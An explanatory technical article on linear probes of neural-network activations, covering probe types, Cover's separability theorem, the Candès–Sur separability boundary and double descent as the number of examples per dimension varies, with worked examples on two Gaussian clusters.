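# When linear probes of neural networks can be trusted, and why their accuracy can collapse

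## What a linear probe measures and what can go wrong

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and the list produced by one chosen layer is the input's representation at that layer. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on these representations, without changing the network, to test whether they are enough to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is an attempt to break into a computer. The classifier is linear because it only multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold.

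Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed throughout a network. They attached probes to ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into classes, and the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point measured. Processing cannot add information about a photograph's class, so the later layers held no more of it than the photograph did. The error fell because that information became easier for a linear rule to extract.

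One reason to keep the probe simple is that a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself, and its success would then be poor evidence about the network. Researchers still disagree about how simple a probe should be, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. Some want a minimal probe, so that its accuracy can be attributed to the representation, while others want the most expressive one available, because a weak probe underestimates the information present.

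Companies now use probes in their products. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a production system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes, some more complex than linear ones, to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. Probes appeal to companies because they need little extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway. Anthropic also lists "emotion probes" among the methods of its welfare assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview.

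Other results are more modest. The probe in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) scored vulnerable code above its repaired version in 61–67% of pairs (guessing would give 50%) when the type of weakness was absent from its training data. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as a probe in every model tested above 410 million parameters.

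The linear representation hypothesis underlies much of this work. It is the claim that neural networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that this claim can be tested only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. It also lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

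### From activations to a verdict

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) investigated whether language models distinguish true statements from false ones. They wrote sets of simple statements, many following a fixed pattern that places a named city in a named country, and ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models. A language model produces a separate vector of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so an experimenter has to choose which vectors to use. Marks and Tegmark kept the vector for the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Other researchers average the vectors for all the tokens of a text. Either way, the result is a table with one row per example, d columns of activations and a label for each row, here "true" or "false".

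The researcher then splits the rows into n training examples, which are used to fit the probe, and held-out examples, which are used to test it. Researchers often use a validation set to make choices such as which layer to probe. When examples are scarce, they can use cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. *It's How You Ask* (2026), for example, used five-fold cross-validation on 2,068 texts with 3,072-dimensional representations, so each fit used about 1,650 examples and the ratio r = d/n was about 1.9. At the best of 29 layers, the probes reached 98.8% accuracy for the dialect of a text and 71.7% for the gender of the name in its sign-off. Having more dimensions than examples is common in this field, and it causes several of the problems described below.

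Fitting produces a weight vector w and a threshold t. For a new representation h, the probe computes the score w·h and classifies h as positive if the score exceeds t. The boundary between positive and negative is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a line across a page. Its tilt depends on w, and changing t shifts it without tilting it. Either w or t can be wrong separately. Raising t reduces false alarms and increases misses but doesn't change the order of the scores. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold on validation data, with a heavy penalty for false alarms on harmless traffic. The AUROC doesn't depend on t. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

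### Three ways to choose the weights

The difference-of-means probe needs almost no machinery. Average the representations of the positive examples to get μ₊, average the negative ones to get μ₋, and set

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

with the threshold usually halfway between the two averages. It takes no account of how the examples scatter around their averages. If some other feature of the statements, such as their topic, varies a great deal along a direction that overlaps with w, that variation leaks into the score.

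The Fisher discriminant probe corrects for this:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a d-by-d table of how much each dimension varies around its class average and how the dimensions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives noisy directions less weight. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) shows the result geometrically. If ellipses shaped like the scatter grow around both class averages until they touch, the boundary is their common tangent. The main difficulty is estimating Σ, which has about 4.7 million separate entries for a 3,072-dimensional representation. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimate has no inverse. In that case, practitioners use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions where the sample varies, or pull the estimate towards a simpler matrix, as *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) does in a probe that separates human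 text from machine text.

Logistic regression, the most common choice, makes no separate estimate of averages or covariances. It treats the score as evidence for a probability and looks for the w and b (b is minus the threshold) that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))),

where the sum runs over the training examples and yᵢ is +1 or −1. Examples on the wrong side of the boundary, or barely on the right side, contribute most. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. But if the training examples are linearly separable, meaning that some hyperplane divides them without error, the sum has no minimum: larger weights always lower it further. The direction of w then drifts, as Marks and Tegmark point out, towards the hyperplane with the widest margin, whose position depends only on the examples nearest to it.

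Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the sum, which stops their growth and keeps the probe from fitting every chance pattern in its sample. With a stronger penalty, the weights vary less from sample to sample and the probe fits the training examples less closely.

### Two clusters in 4,096 dimensions

An artificial case with exact answers makes it easier to see what each kind of failure does. Suppose the representations of two equally common classes form two Gaussian clusters in d = 4,096 dimensions. The noise within each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two means lie a distance m = 3 apart. (Real activations are never this tidy.)

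Only a point's position along the line through the two means helps tell the classes apart. Along that line, one class centres on +1.5 and the other on −1.5, so the best threshold is 0. A point from either class falls on the correct side with probability Φ(m/2) = Φ(1.5) = 93.3%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and this is the best possible accuracy. A curved boundary could not do better, because the optimal boundary between two Gaussian clusters of the same shape is linear.

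If a probe's weight vector is at an angle θ to that line and the threshold stays at the midpoint, the separation along the weight vector shrinks to m cos θ, and the probe's accuracy is Φ((m/2) cos θ). An error of 26 degrees lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. At 60 degrees accuracy is 77.3%, and at a right angle it is 50%.

Finding the line is the hard part because points of opposite classes are barely farther apart than points of the same class. Small differences in 4,096 directions add up, so two points of the same class typically lie about 90.51 apart, compared with about 90.56 for two points of opposite classes. With unlimited examples, all three kinds of probe would find the same direction in this case, so any disagreement between them comes from having too few examples.

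### Four kinds of accuracy

Training accuracy is the share of its own training examples that the probe classifies correctly. It can reach 100% in the two-cluster example, where the best possible accuracy on new examples is 93.3%. The excess comes entirely from fitting noise. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features could fit any labels, even random ones, and that its measurements would then be meaningless.

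Held-out accuracy is a probe's accuracy on new examples from the same source as its training data. The ceiling is the best accuracy any linear rule could reach on that source, and a probe can score above it only by luck on a small test set. For the two clusters, the ceiling is 93.3%. A probe that scores 77.3% is 16 points below it because of a poor fit, and more training examples would recover most of those points. The remaining 6.7 points are lost because the clusters overlap, so more examples would not recover them.

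A low probe score on a real network is hard to interpret because nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy. The score also depends on how researchers define the label. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, but when the researchers relabelled the squares as the current player's or the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. The low score came from the choice of labels rather than from missing information.

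High accuracy on held-out data does not guarantee accuracy after a distribution shift, when the probe is tested on data that differ from the training source. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

### Three claims that one number cannot settle

High held-out accuracy most directly supports the claim that the label is predictable from the representation, but even this claim depends on comparing the accuracy with a suitable baseline. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions from the system's operator and the user, and trained probes to predict which it would follow. At their best layers, the Fisher probe reached 97% accuracy, logistic regression 92% and difference of means 81%. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected. But a classifier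 that saw only a description of each prompt (the type of conflict and the style of wording), and no activations, reached 80%. The Fisher probe beat this baseline by 17 points, while the difference-of-means probe beat it by only 1, so the latter found almost nothing in the activations beyond what the prompt description already provided.

A further claim is that the probe's direction is repeatable, meaning that the same kind of probe, fitted to a fresh sample from the same source, points in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine between the two weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two probes can be equally accurate and still point in very different directions. In the two-cluster example, two probes that are each 60 degrees off the true line, with unrelated errors, are both 77.3% accurate, but the cosine between them is only 0.25.

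Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared the directions found by their three kinds of probe. The average cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.30 between Fisher and logistic regression but 0.02 between Fisher and difference of means, only slightly above the 0.012 expected for two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions. The formulas estimate different vectors whenever the noise is uneven, and would then disagree even with unlimited data, so this is not quite a test of repeatability. It is still a good reason to be wary of claims about "the" direction of a concept that rest on one accurate probe.

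The strongest claim is that the network organises its representation around the concept. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) contrasts a representation in which the concept accounts for most of the variation with one in which it is a small linear part of a much larger curved structure. A probe can succeed on both. In the two-cluster example, the difference between the classes contributes only 2.25 of the 4,098.25 units of total variance, or about 0.05%, yet a linear rule can reach 93.3% accuracy.

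A probe can find a direction that the network doesn't use, so testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added the Fisher direction to the model's activations as it generated text. Although this direction separated the outcomes best, adding it raised the share of coherent answers that obeyed the operator only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions, one for each type of conflict they tested, raised the share to 53.0%.

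Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, observes that probes can be accurate in some regimes and collapse in others, and proposes a condition on the spectrum of the representation to distinguish them. A collapse is a large fall in accuracy, towards chance or below it, after a modest change in n, d or the data. A regime is a range of n, d and kinds of data in which one cause dominates the probe's error. For example, a probe fitted to a few hundred points from the two clusters makes most of its mistakes because its weight vector points the wrong way. With a few million points, the direction is nearly perfect, and almost every mistake comes from the overlap of the clusters. If the same probe is then applied to data whose clusters lie elsewhere, that shift can become the main cause of error.

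## Why high-dimensional data can be separated even with random labels

A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional representations can classify 4,096 training examples without an error even if a coin toss decided every label. The probe makes no errors if the score w·hᵢ of each example equals its label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. For n examples and d dimensions, this condition gives n linear equations in d unknown weights. If n is no larger than d and no representation is a linear combination of the others, the equations have a solution for any labels.

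Separating the two classes is easier than solving these equations because each score needs only the right sign, so it remains possible with more than d examples. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) worked out how many more examples a single artificial neuron can separate. Such a neuron computes the same thing as a linear probe.

### Counting the labellings

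There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points with two classes. Cover counted the labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

C(n, d) = 2 × [binom(n−1, 0) + binom(n−1, 1) + … + binom(n−1, d−1)],

where binom(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. The count holds for points in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Beyond that, it makes no difference where the points lie.

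Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of n points that some hyperplane separates, and add a new point. If a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two separable new ones. If none can, the new point has only one possible label. Making a hyperplane pass through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so C(n, d−1) of the old labellings extend in two ways. Hence

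C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).

This is the rule that builds Pascal's triangle. Starting from C(1, d) = 2, it produces the sum above.

Dividing C(n, d) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a random labelling is separable. For d = 5 and n = 10, the sum in brackets is 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 = 256, so 512 of the 1,024 labellings are separable and the probability is 0.5. For n = 20, only 10,072 of the 1,048,576 labellings are separable, so the probability is about 0.01.

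By this formula, the probability of separation equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When n = 2d, the number of tosses is odd and fewer than half must be heads, so the probability is one half for every d. Cover called 2d the separating capacity, which is two random examples per weight. A probe with an adjustable threshold has one more number to fit, so d + 1 replaces d in the formula, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) notes. At 4,096 dimensions, that raises the capacity only from 8,192 to 8,194.

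The drop in probability around n = 2d becomes sharper as d grows, because the number of heads varies by an amount proportional to √n while n itself grows faster. Orhan's normal approximation simplifies to

P(separable) ≈ Φ((2d − n)/√n).

With d = 5, the probability falls from 97% at n = 6 to 1% at n = 20, so the number of examples has to more than triple. With d = 4,096, it falls from 99% at about 7,980 examples to 1% at about 8,410, an increase of about 5%. (The peak in held-out error that some probes show near n = d is a separate effect.)

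Cover's result applies to any classifier that is linear in its weights, even if its boundary is curved. A probe that also uses squares and products of activations has about 8.4 million weights at d = 4,096. It could therefore fit random labels on up to about 16.8 million examples in general position, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

### What the fit leaves open

When one hyperplane separates randomly labelled examples, many others usually do too, and they can classify new points differently. Cover called a new point ambiguous if one separating hyperplane would put it in the positive class and another in the negative class. By his formula, about 98% of new points are ambiguous for 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions with random but separable labels. At three examples per dimension, random labels are almost never separable, but when they are, about half of new points are still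 ambiguous.

Cover's calculation leaves out that examples of the same class tend to bunch together in real data, and that training methods tend to place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Both tendencies can make a probe accurate on new examples even though a very different hyperplane would also have separated the training data.

### Labels that depend on the activations

Researchers rarely probe for random labels. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found where separation stops when the labels depend on the features. In their model, the features h are Gaussian, with any invertible covariance matrix, and an example is positive with probability σ(β₀ + β·h), where σ(t) = eᵗ/(1 + eᵗ). A nonzero intercept β₀ makes one class more common than the other, and γ₀, the standard deviation of β·h, measures the strength of the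 signal.

Let n and d grow while r = d/n approaches a fixed value. The probability that the training examples are separable then tends to 1 if r is above a boundary r\*, and to 0 if r is below it. The boundary is

r\* = min over t₀ and t₁ of E[(t₀Y + t₁V − Z)₊²].

The symbols describe a random example:

- X is its position along the direction β, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- Y is its label, which is +1 with probability σ(β₀ + γ₀X) and −1 otherwise.
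- V is the product YX, which is positive when the label agrees with the position.
- Z is a standard normal variable independent of the others.
- The subscript + turns negative values into zero, E takes the average, and t₀ and t₁ are the two numbers that make this average smallest.

The proof treats a list of n scores, one per example and each multiplied by that example's label, as a point in n-dimensional space. Classification is perfect when every entry in the list is positive. The d − 1 feature dimensions that carry no signal can produce only the lists in a random subspace of dimension d − 1. The lists that can be made all positive by adding a suitable threshold and weight on the signal direction form a cone whose effective dimension is about n(1 − r\*). A random subspace and a cone almost always meet away from the origin if their dimensions add up to clearly more than n, and almost always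 meet only at the origin if the total is clearly less. The two therefore meet away from the origin, and the data are separable, when d + n(1 − r\*) exceeds n, which is the same as r > r\*.

With balanced classes and no signal, the best choice is t₀ = t₁ = 0. The expression then reduces to the average of Z², with negative values of Z counted as zero. This average is 1/2, which recovers Cover's boundary of n = 2d.

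A signal makes V positive for most examples. A negative t₁ then makes most of the values inside the brackets negative, so they add nothing to the average and r\* falls. Unequal classes also lower r\*, through t₀, because if most labels are +1, a negative t₀ lowers the value for most examples. If every example has the same label, the threshold alone separates the data. Candès and Sur show that r\* drops to 0 as either the signal or the imbalance grows without limit.

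They checked the theorem by simulation, with n = 4,000 and 50 repeats for each setting of the dimension and the model's parameters. To find out whether a dataset was separable, they used a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. It maximises

Σᵢ yᵢ(b + w·hᵢ)

on the condition that every term is at least zero and that b and every weight lie between −1 and 1. Setting everything to zero always satisfies the conditions. If the software finds nothing better, the classes overlap. If it finds a positive total, a separating hyperplane exists (apart from borderline cases with points exactly on the hyperplane, which have zero probability for Gaussian features).

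The simulated change from overlap to separation closely followed the predicted curve. When 90% of the labels were positive and unrelated to the features, the theoretical boundary was d/n = 0.255. In the simulations, the classes overlapped in every repeat below 0.24 and were separable in every repeat above 0.28. At d = 4,096, this boundary corresponds to about 16,000 examples, nearly twice the number for balanced labels. With 10,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, balanced random labels would almost never be separable, but random labels split 90 to 10 almost always would be.

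### The boundary for the two clusters

The theorem assumes a single Gaussian cloud, so it does not quite cover the two-cluster example. The same geometric argument still applies, because every dimension except the one through the two means is Gaussian noise. Here V is normal with mean m/2 and standard deviation 1, and minimising the formula numerically gives the following values for d = 4,096.

| Class separation m | Best possible accuracy | Boundary r\* | Examples at the boundary |
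|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random labels) | 50% | 0.500 | 8,192 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.427 | about 9,600 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 0.270 | about 15,200 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 0.130 | about 31,500 |

At m = 3, a probe can reach 100% training accuracy on as many as 31,000 examples. About 2,000 of them lie on the wrong side of the ideal boundary, but the probe can fit these using chance patterns in the other 4,095 dimensions. With a stronger real signal, the probe can fit even more examples perfectly, because a smaller share of them depends on chance patterns.

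### Features that are not Gaussian

*The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Tang and Ye, 2020) extends the theorem to other formulas for the probability of a positive label and to elliptical distributions, which have the same oval contours as a Gaussian but can have more extreme values. A sharp boundary still exists, but its position depends on the distribution of the features along the signal direction. Tang and Ye warn that the formula may fail when their assumptions don't hold, as with features based on a log-normal distribution. For real activations, r\* is therefore a guide, while the linear program checks separability directly.

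A more serious complication is that real data may not fill the space. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) replaces Cover's general-position condition with one suited to data made up of low-dimensional pieces. Among the pieces that random examples fall in with positive probability, the one that spans the fewest dimensions sets the capacity, which is twice that number of dimensions. If all the representations lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, for instance, the capacity would be 1,000 examples instead of 8,192. A curved piece can span far more dimensions than its own dimension. For example, a one-dimensional curve that twists through space can span every direction. A probe's failure to separate fewer than d examples therefore suggests that the representations are confined to fewer than d dimensions, or that near-identical inputs have opposite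 labels.

However, the confinement has to be exact. As Candès and Sur point out, multiplying the features by any invertible matrix does not change whether they are separable. A direction in which the activations vary by a thousandth of the usual amount therefore counts as a full dimension, even though a probe would need weights a thousand times larger to use it. Regularisation penalises such large weights, so a regularised probe may fail to fit labels that the linear program shows are separable.

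### Logistic regression beyond the boundary

Logistic regression without regularisation almost always has a single best set of weights below r\* and none above it, where larger weights always lower the loss. For an example with a margin yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b) of 1, the loss is 0.313. Doubling the weights and the threshold reduces it to 0.127, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.00005. In practice, the software stops when its improvements fall below some tolerance or it reaches a step limit, so the size of the weights, and with it the probe's apparent confidence, depends on when it stopped.

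The direction of the probe's weights also depends on the penalty and the length of training. With balanced classes, the first step of gradient descent from zero weights points exactly along the difference between the class means, and a very strong penalty gives almost the same direction. Long training with little or no penalty moves the probe towards the hyperplane with the widest margin. Changing only the penalty can therefore turn one kind of probe into the other, with training accuracy at or near 100% over much of the range of penalties.

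The optimisation algorithm also affects which weights a probe learns. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, note that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, approaches the widest-margin direction on separable data. They found that Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, produced noticeably different weights. Because the length of a weight vector is hard to interpret when the weights can grow without limit, they analysed only its direction.

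### 148 concepts, all separable

The same study gives an example of perfect separation in a real network. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probed activations from a late layer of ResNet-50 for objects such as cars, dogs and buildings. Their images came from Broden, a dataset that marks where each object appears in an image. They kept the 148 objects that appeared in at least 150 images and covered at least 1% of the image. For each object, they trained a logistic-regression probe without regularisation on 50 images with the object and 50 without, and tested it on 100 of each.

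All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly, which was expected because each had only 100 examples and far more than 100 dimensions. Shuffled labels would almost certainly have given the same result. Average accuracy on the test images was about 81%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the probes had learned something that generalized to new images.

To learn what they had found, the researchers trained a second set of probes without any pictures of the target object. For the concept "horse", for example, they collected horse-free images that the original probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a new probe to distinguish these from ordinary horse-free images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then tested the new probes on the real concepts, and average accuracy was 74%. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.62. Much of the original accuracy therefore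 seems to have come from things that tend to accompany the object, such as grass around a horse. In a related test, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, and the accuracy of the standard probes fell from 83% to 55%. (The 83% is an average over five repeats of the experiment.)

### When a perfect fit is evidence

How to interpret perfect training accuracy depends on how the number of examples compares with the boundary for random labels with the same class balance. With 10,000 balanced examples in 4,096 dimensions, a perfect fit would be strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations, because random labels would almost never allow one. With only 5,000 balanced examples, or 10,000 split 90 to 10, it would be no evidence. Even a perfect fit well beyond the boundary would not guarantee that the probe will classify new examples equally well. With 10,000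 examples, the two clusters are separable in training, yet no probe can exceed 93.3% accuracy on new data.

Separability in training also doesn't mean that a probe will do badly on new data. The dialect and gender probes in *It's How You Ask* both had so few training examples that a hyperplane could separate them under almost any labels, but on held-out texts the dialect probe was nearly perfect and the gender probe was much weaker.

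## How accuracy depends on the number of examples per dimension

A probe's accuracy on new examples depends on the angle between its weight vector and the direction that really separates the classes. More data usually improves that angle, but not for every probe. On the two clusters, a difference-of-means probe gets better with every increase in n. An unregularised Fisher discriminant probe reaches 79% accuracy with 1,460 examples, falls to 50% with 4,096, and needs about 6,470 to get back to 79%. (The percentages for the two clusters in this section are calculations, from formulas that become exact as n and d grow together.)

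### Difference of means improves smoothly

If each class has n/2 training examples, each estimated class mean differs from the true mean by random noise with variance 2/n in every dimension. The variances add when one mean is subtracted from the other, so the difference has noise with variance 4/n in every dimension. Over d dimensions, the squared length of this error is about 4d/n = 4r. Nearly all of the error is perpendicular to the true line between the means, because that line spans only one of the 4,096 dimensions.

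The weight vector is therefore the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are the true difference, of length m, and the error, of length 2√r. Its angle θ to the true line satisfies

cos θ = m/√(m² + 4r) = 1/√(1 + 4r/m²),

and since accuracy is Φ((m/2) cos θ),

accuracy ≈ Φ((m/2)/√(1 + 4r/m²)).

The threshold also has an error, but only of about 1/√n noise units, which is negligible here.

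With 400 examples, r is 10.24 and the error has length 6.4, more than twice that of the true difference. The weight vector points 65 degrees away from the true line, yet the probe is 74% accurate. With 4,096 examples, the angle is 34 degrees and accuracy is 89%. With 40,000, the angle is 12 degrees and accuracy is 93%, close to the ceiling of 93.3%. Accuracy changes smoothly with r.

### What inverting the covariance does

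The Fisher probe multiplies the same difference of means by the inverse of the estimated covariance. In the two-cluster example, the noise is the same in every direction, so multiplying by the inverse of the true covariance would leave the vector unchanged, and any change the probe makes comes from error in the estimate.

The estimated covariance is far from the true one when the number of examples, n, is close to the number of dimensions, d. Its eigenvalues are the sample's variances along its own principal directions. They should all be 1, but according to random-matrix theory they spread out between (1 − √r)² and (1 + √r)², where r = d/n. With 4,096 dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.47 for 40,960 examples, 0.086 for 8,192 and 0.00016 for 4,200. The probe uses the inverse of this covariance, so with 4,200 examples it stretches one direction about 6,400-fold simply because the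 sample happened to vary very little along it. *Memorizing without overfitting* (Rocks and Mehta, 2020) describes such directions as poorly sampled.

The size of the damage follows from two averages. For these eigenvalues λ, the average of 1/λ is 1/(1 − r) and the average of 1/λ² is 1/(1 − r)³. The cosine between the vector before and after the multiplication is the first average divided by the square root of the second, which is √(1 − r). This extra tilt has nothing to do with the error in the means, so the two cosines multiply:

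accuracy ≈ Φ((m/2) √(1 − r)/√(1 + 4r/m²)), for n above d.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers* (Raudys, 1998) gives the same approximation in a different notation, with one factor for errors in the estimated means and another for errors in the estimated covariance. It predicts that the Fisher probe's accuracy will be 92% with 40,960 examples, 83% with 8,192 and 58% with 4,200. With 4,200 examples, the covariance step alone turns the vector by 81 degrees.

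### Why more examples can make the probe worse

With fewer examples than dimensions, the probe has to use a pseudo-inverse, usually of the covariance of all the training examples together. This is equivalent to fitting the labels +1 and −1 by least squares and choosing the shortest weight vector that reproduces every label exactly. Statisticians call the result the pseudo-Fisher discriminant.

Reproducing every label exactly is a severe demand. All the positive examples must receive the same score, and so must all the negative ones. The weight vector therefore has to be perpendicular to the difference between any two examples of the same class. Those differences take up n − 2 dimensions, and the probe can use only the part of the difference of means that lies in the dimensions left over. That part has a share of about 1 − n/d of the squared length, so the cosine is √(1 − n/d), or √(1 − 1/r),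 and

accuracy ≈ Φ((m/2) √(1 − 1/r)/√(1 + 4r/m²)), for n below d.

(Taking the pseudo-inverse of the within-class covariance instead gives a less accurate probe below n = d, which also falls to 50% there.)

Each new example improves the estimate of the means but also removes one of the dimensions that the probe is free to use. In the two-cluster example, the first effect is larger up to about 1,460 examples, so accuracy rises. After that, accuracy falls until n = d, where no free dimensions are left. Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, derived the exact error of least-squares classifiers on two Gaussian clusters for both sides of n = d, and their result reduces to the two formulas above. They point out that accuracy at n = d tends to 50% however far apart the classes are. In simulations with 500 training examples, averaged over 300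 repeats, the error followed their curves closely.

Surprisingly, deleting 2,636 of the 4,096 examples at this point would raise the probe's accuracy from 50% to 79%. Adding 4,096 columns of pure noise to the activations would do almost as well, raising accuracy to 78%, because it doubles d. Krämer (2009), in *On the Peaking Phenomenon of the Lasso in Model Selection*, credits two colleagues with observing that discriminant analysis at n = d improves when uninformative variables are added to the model. Skurichina and Duin (1999), in *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features*, proposed adding such variables deliberately.

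### From a statistical oddity to double descent

*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) dates the first observation of the peak in error at n = d to 1989, for the pseudo-Fisher discriminant. In 1998 Raudys and Duin approximated the learning curve (error as a function of the number of examples) and split it into terms with separate causes. *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) explains that one of these terms raises the error as the number of examples grows. This term comes from the smallest eigenvalues, which are hard to estimate but strongly affect the pseudo-inverse.

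The phenomenon became widely known about twenty years later, when Belkin and colleagues described "double descent" in neural networks and other popular methods. As they enlarged a model, its error on new data fell, rose to a peak near the size at which the model could just fit its training data, and then fell again. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), a reply to that work, pointed out that earlier papers had already shown such curves, including on real data. The newer studies mostly vary the size of the model. For a linear probe on a given layer, d is fixed, so the number of labelled examples usually determines how close the probe is to the peak.

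Least-squares regression shows the mechanism most simply. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, study labels that are a linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ². The part of the prediction error that comes from fitting this noise, called the variance, equals σ²/n times the sum of the inverses of the nonzero eigenvalues when the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance. In the limit of large n and d this becomes

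- σ² r/(1 − r) when n is above d,
- σ²/(r − 1) when n is below d.

The variance equals σ² at two examples per dimension (r = 0.5). It rises to 9σ² at r = 0.9 and 99σ² at r = 0.99, becomes infinite at r = 1, then falls to 10σ² at r = 1.1 and σ² at r = 2. With fewer examples than dimensions (r > 1), there is also a bias of (1 − 1/r) times the squared length of the true weight vector, because the examples do not span every direction and the probe sets its weights to zero in the directions they miss. Classification accuracy changes less sharply than squared error, since a useless classifier is still right half the time.

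With real activations, the peak may not fall exactly at n = d. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) reports several peaks below n = d for structured data such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and attributes them to the data's uneven covariance. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) argues that the peak's location depends on the assumptions about the data, and that a peak can also occur when there are more examples than dimensions.

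### Logistic regression and maximum-margin probes

The behaviour of logistic regression changes at the separability boundary r\*, rather than at n = d, because it is not fitted to reproduce the labels exactly. *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2020) analyses unregularised logistic regression trained to convergence, which gives the maximum-margin probe whenever the data are separable. When the number of examples was fixed and the probe used more and more of the features, the error peaked at r\*. Since r\* is always below 1/2, the peak comes when there are more than two examples per dimension.

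This peak is much milder than the one for least squares. Kini and Thrampoulidis found that the error of logistic regression changed little around its boundary, while the error of least squares rose and fell sharply around n = d. The last column of this table comes from applying the formulas of Deng and colleagues to the two clusters. Above about 31,500 examples, the clusters are no longer separable, so there is no maximum-margin probe.

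| Examples n | Difference of means | Fisher, unregularised | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| 1,460 | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| 4,096 | 89% | 50% | 84% |
| 8,192 | 91% | 83% | 85% |
| 20,480 | 92% | 90% | 87% |
| 40,960 | 93% | 92% | none |

The maximum-margin probe never gets worse as examples are added, but it improves slowly. Increasing n from 4,096 to 20,480 raises its accuracy by only about three points, because the probe depends mainly on the examples nearest the boundary, and many of those are there due to noise. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) cites experiments by Duin in which a support vector machine, the standard maximum-margin classifier, also showed no peak in error. A researcher who switches from least squares to logistic regression near n = d could therefore see accuracy rise by more than 30 points even though the activations haven't changed.

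### When difference of means is the worse choice

Difference of means does best everywhere in the table because the noise in this example is the same in all directions. That leaves no covariance to correct for, so the Fisher probe loses accuracy by relying on an estimate it doesn't need.

Raudys gives two examples that show how much the spread of noise across directions matters. Both have 100 dimensions and a best possible error of 3%. In the first, the classes differ along the noisiest direction, and the other 99 directions have comparatively little noise. A difference-of-means probe needs only five examples per class to reach an error of 3.2%. In the second, the classes differ slightly along a direction with almost no noise, while the other 99 directions are noisy. With 200 examples per class, the same kind of probe is wrong on 49.7% of new points. With the same number of examples, the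 Fisher probe has an error of 5.8% in both cases.

When n > d, the Fisher probe's accuracy depends only on r and on the class separation measured in units of the noise along each direction. The distribution of the noise doesn't otherwise matter, because stretching or squeezing the space changes the estimated covariance in a way that cancels out. The Fisher probe's estimation error always depends on the full number of dimensions, d. The error for difference of means depends instead on an effective number of dimensions, which can be close to 1 or far larger than d, depending on where the noise lies.

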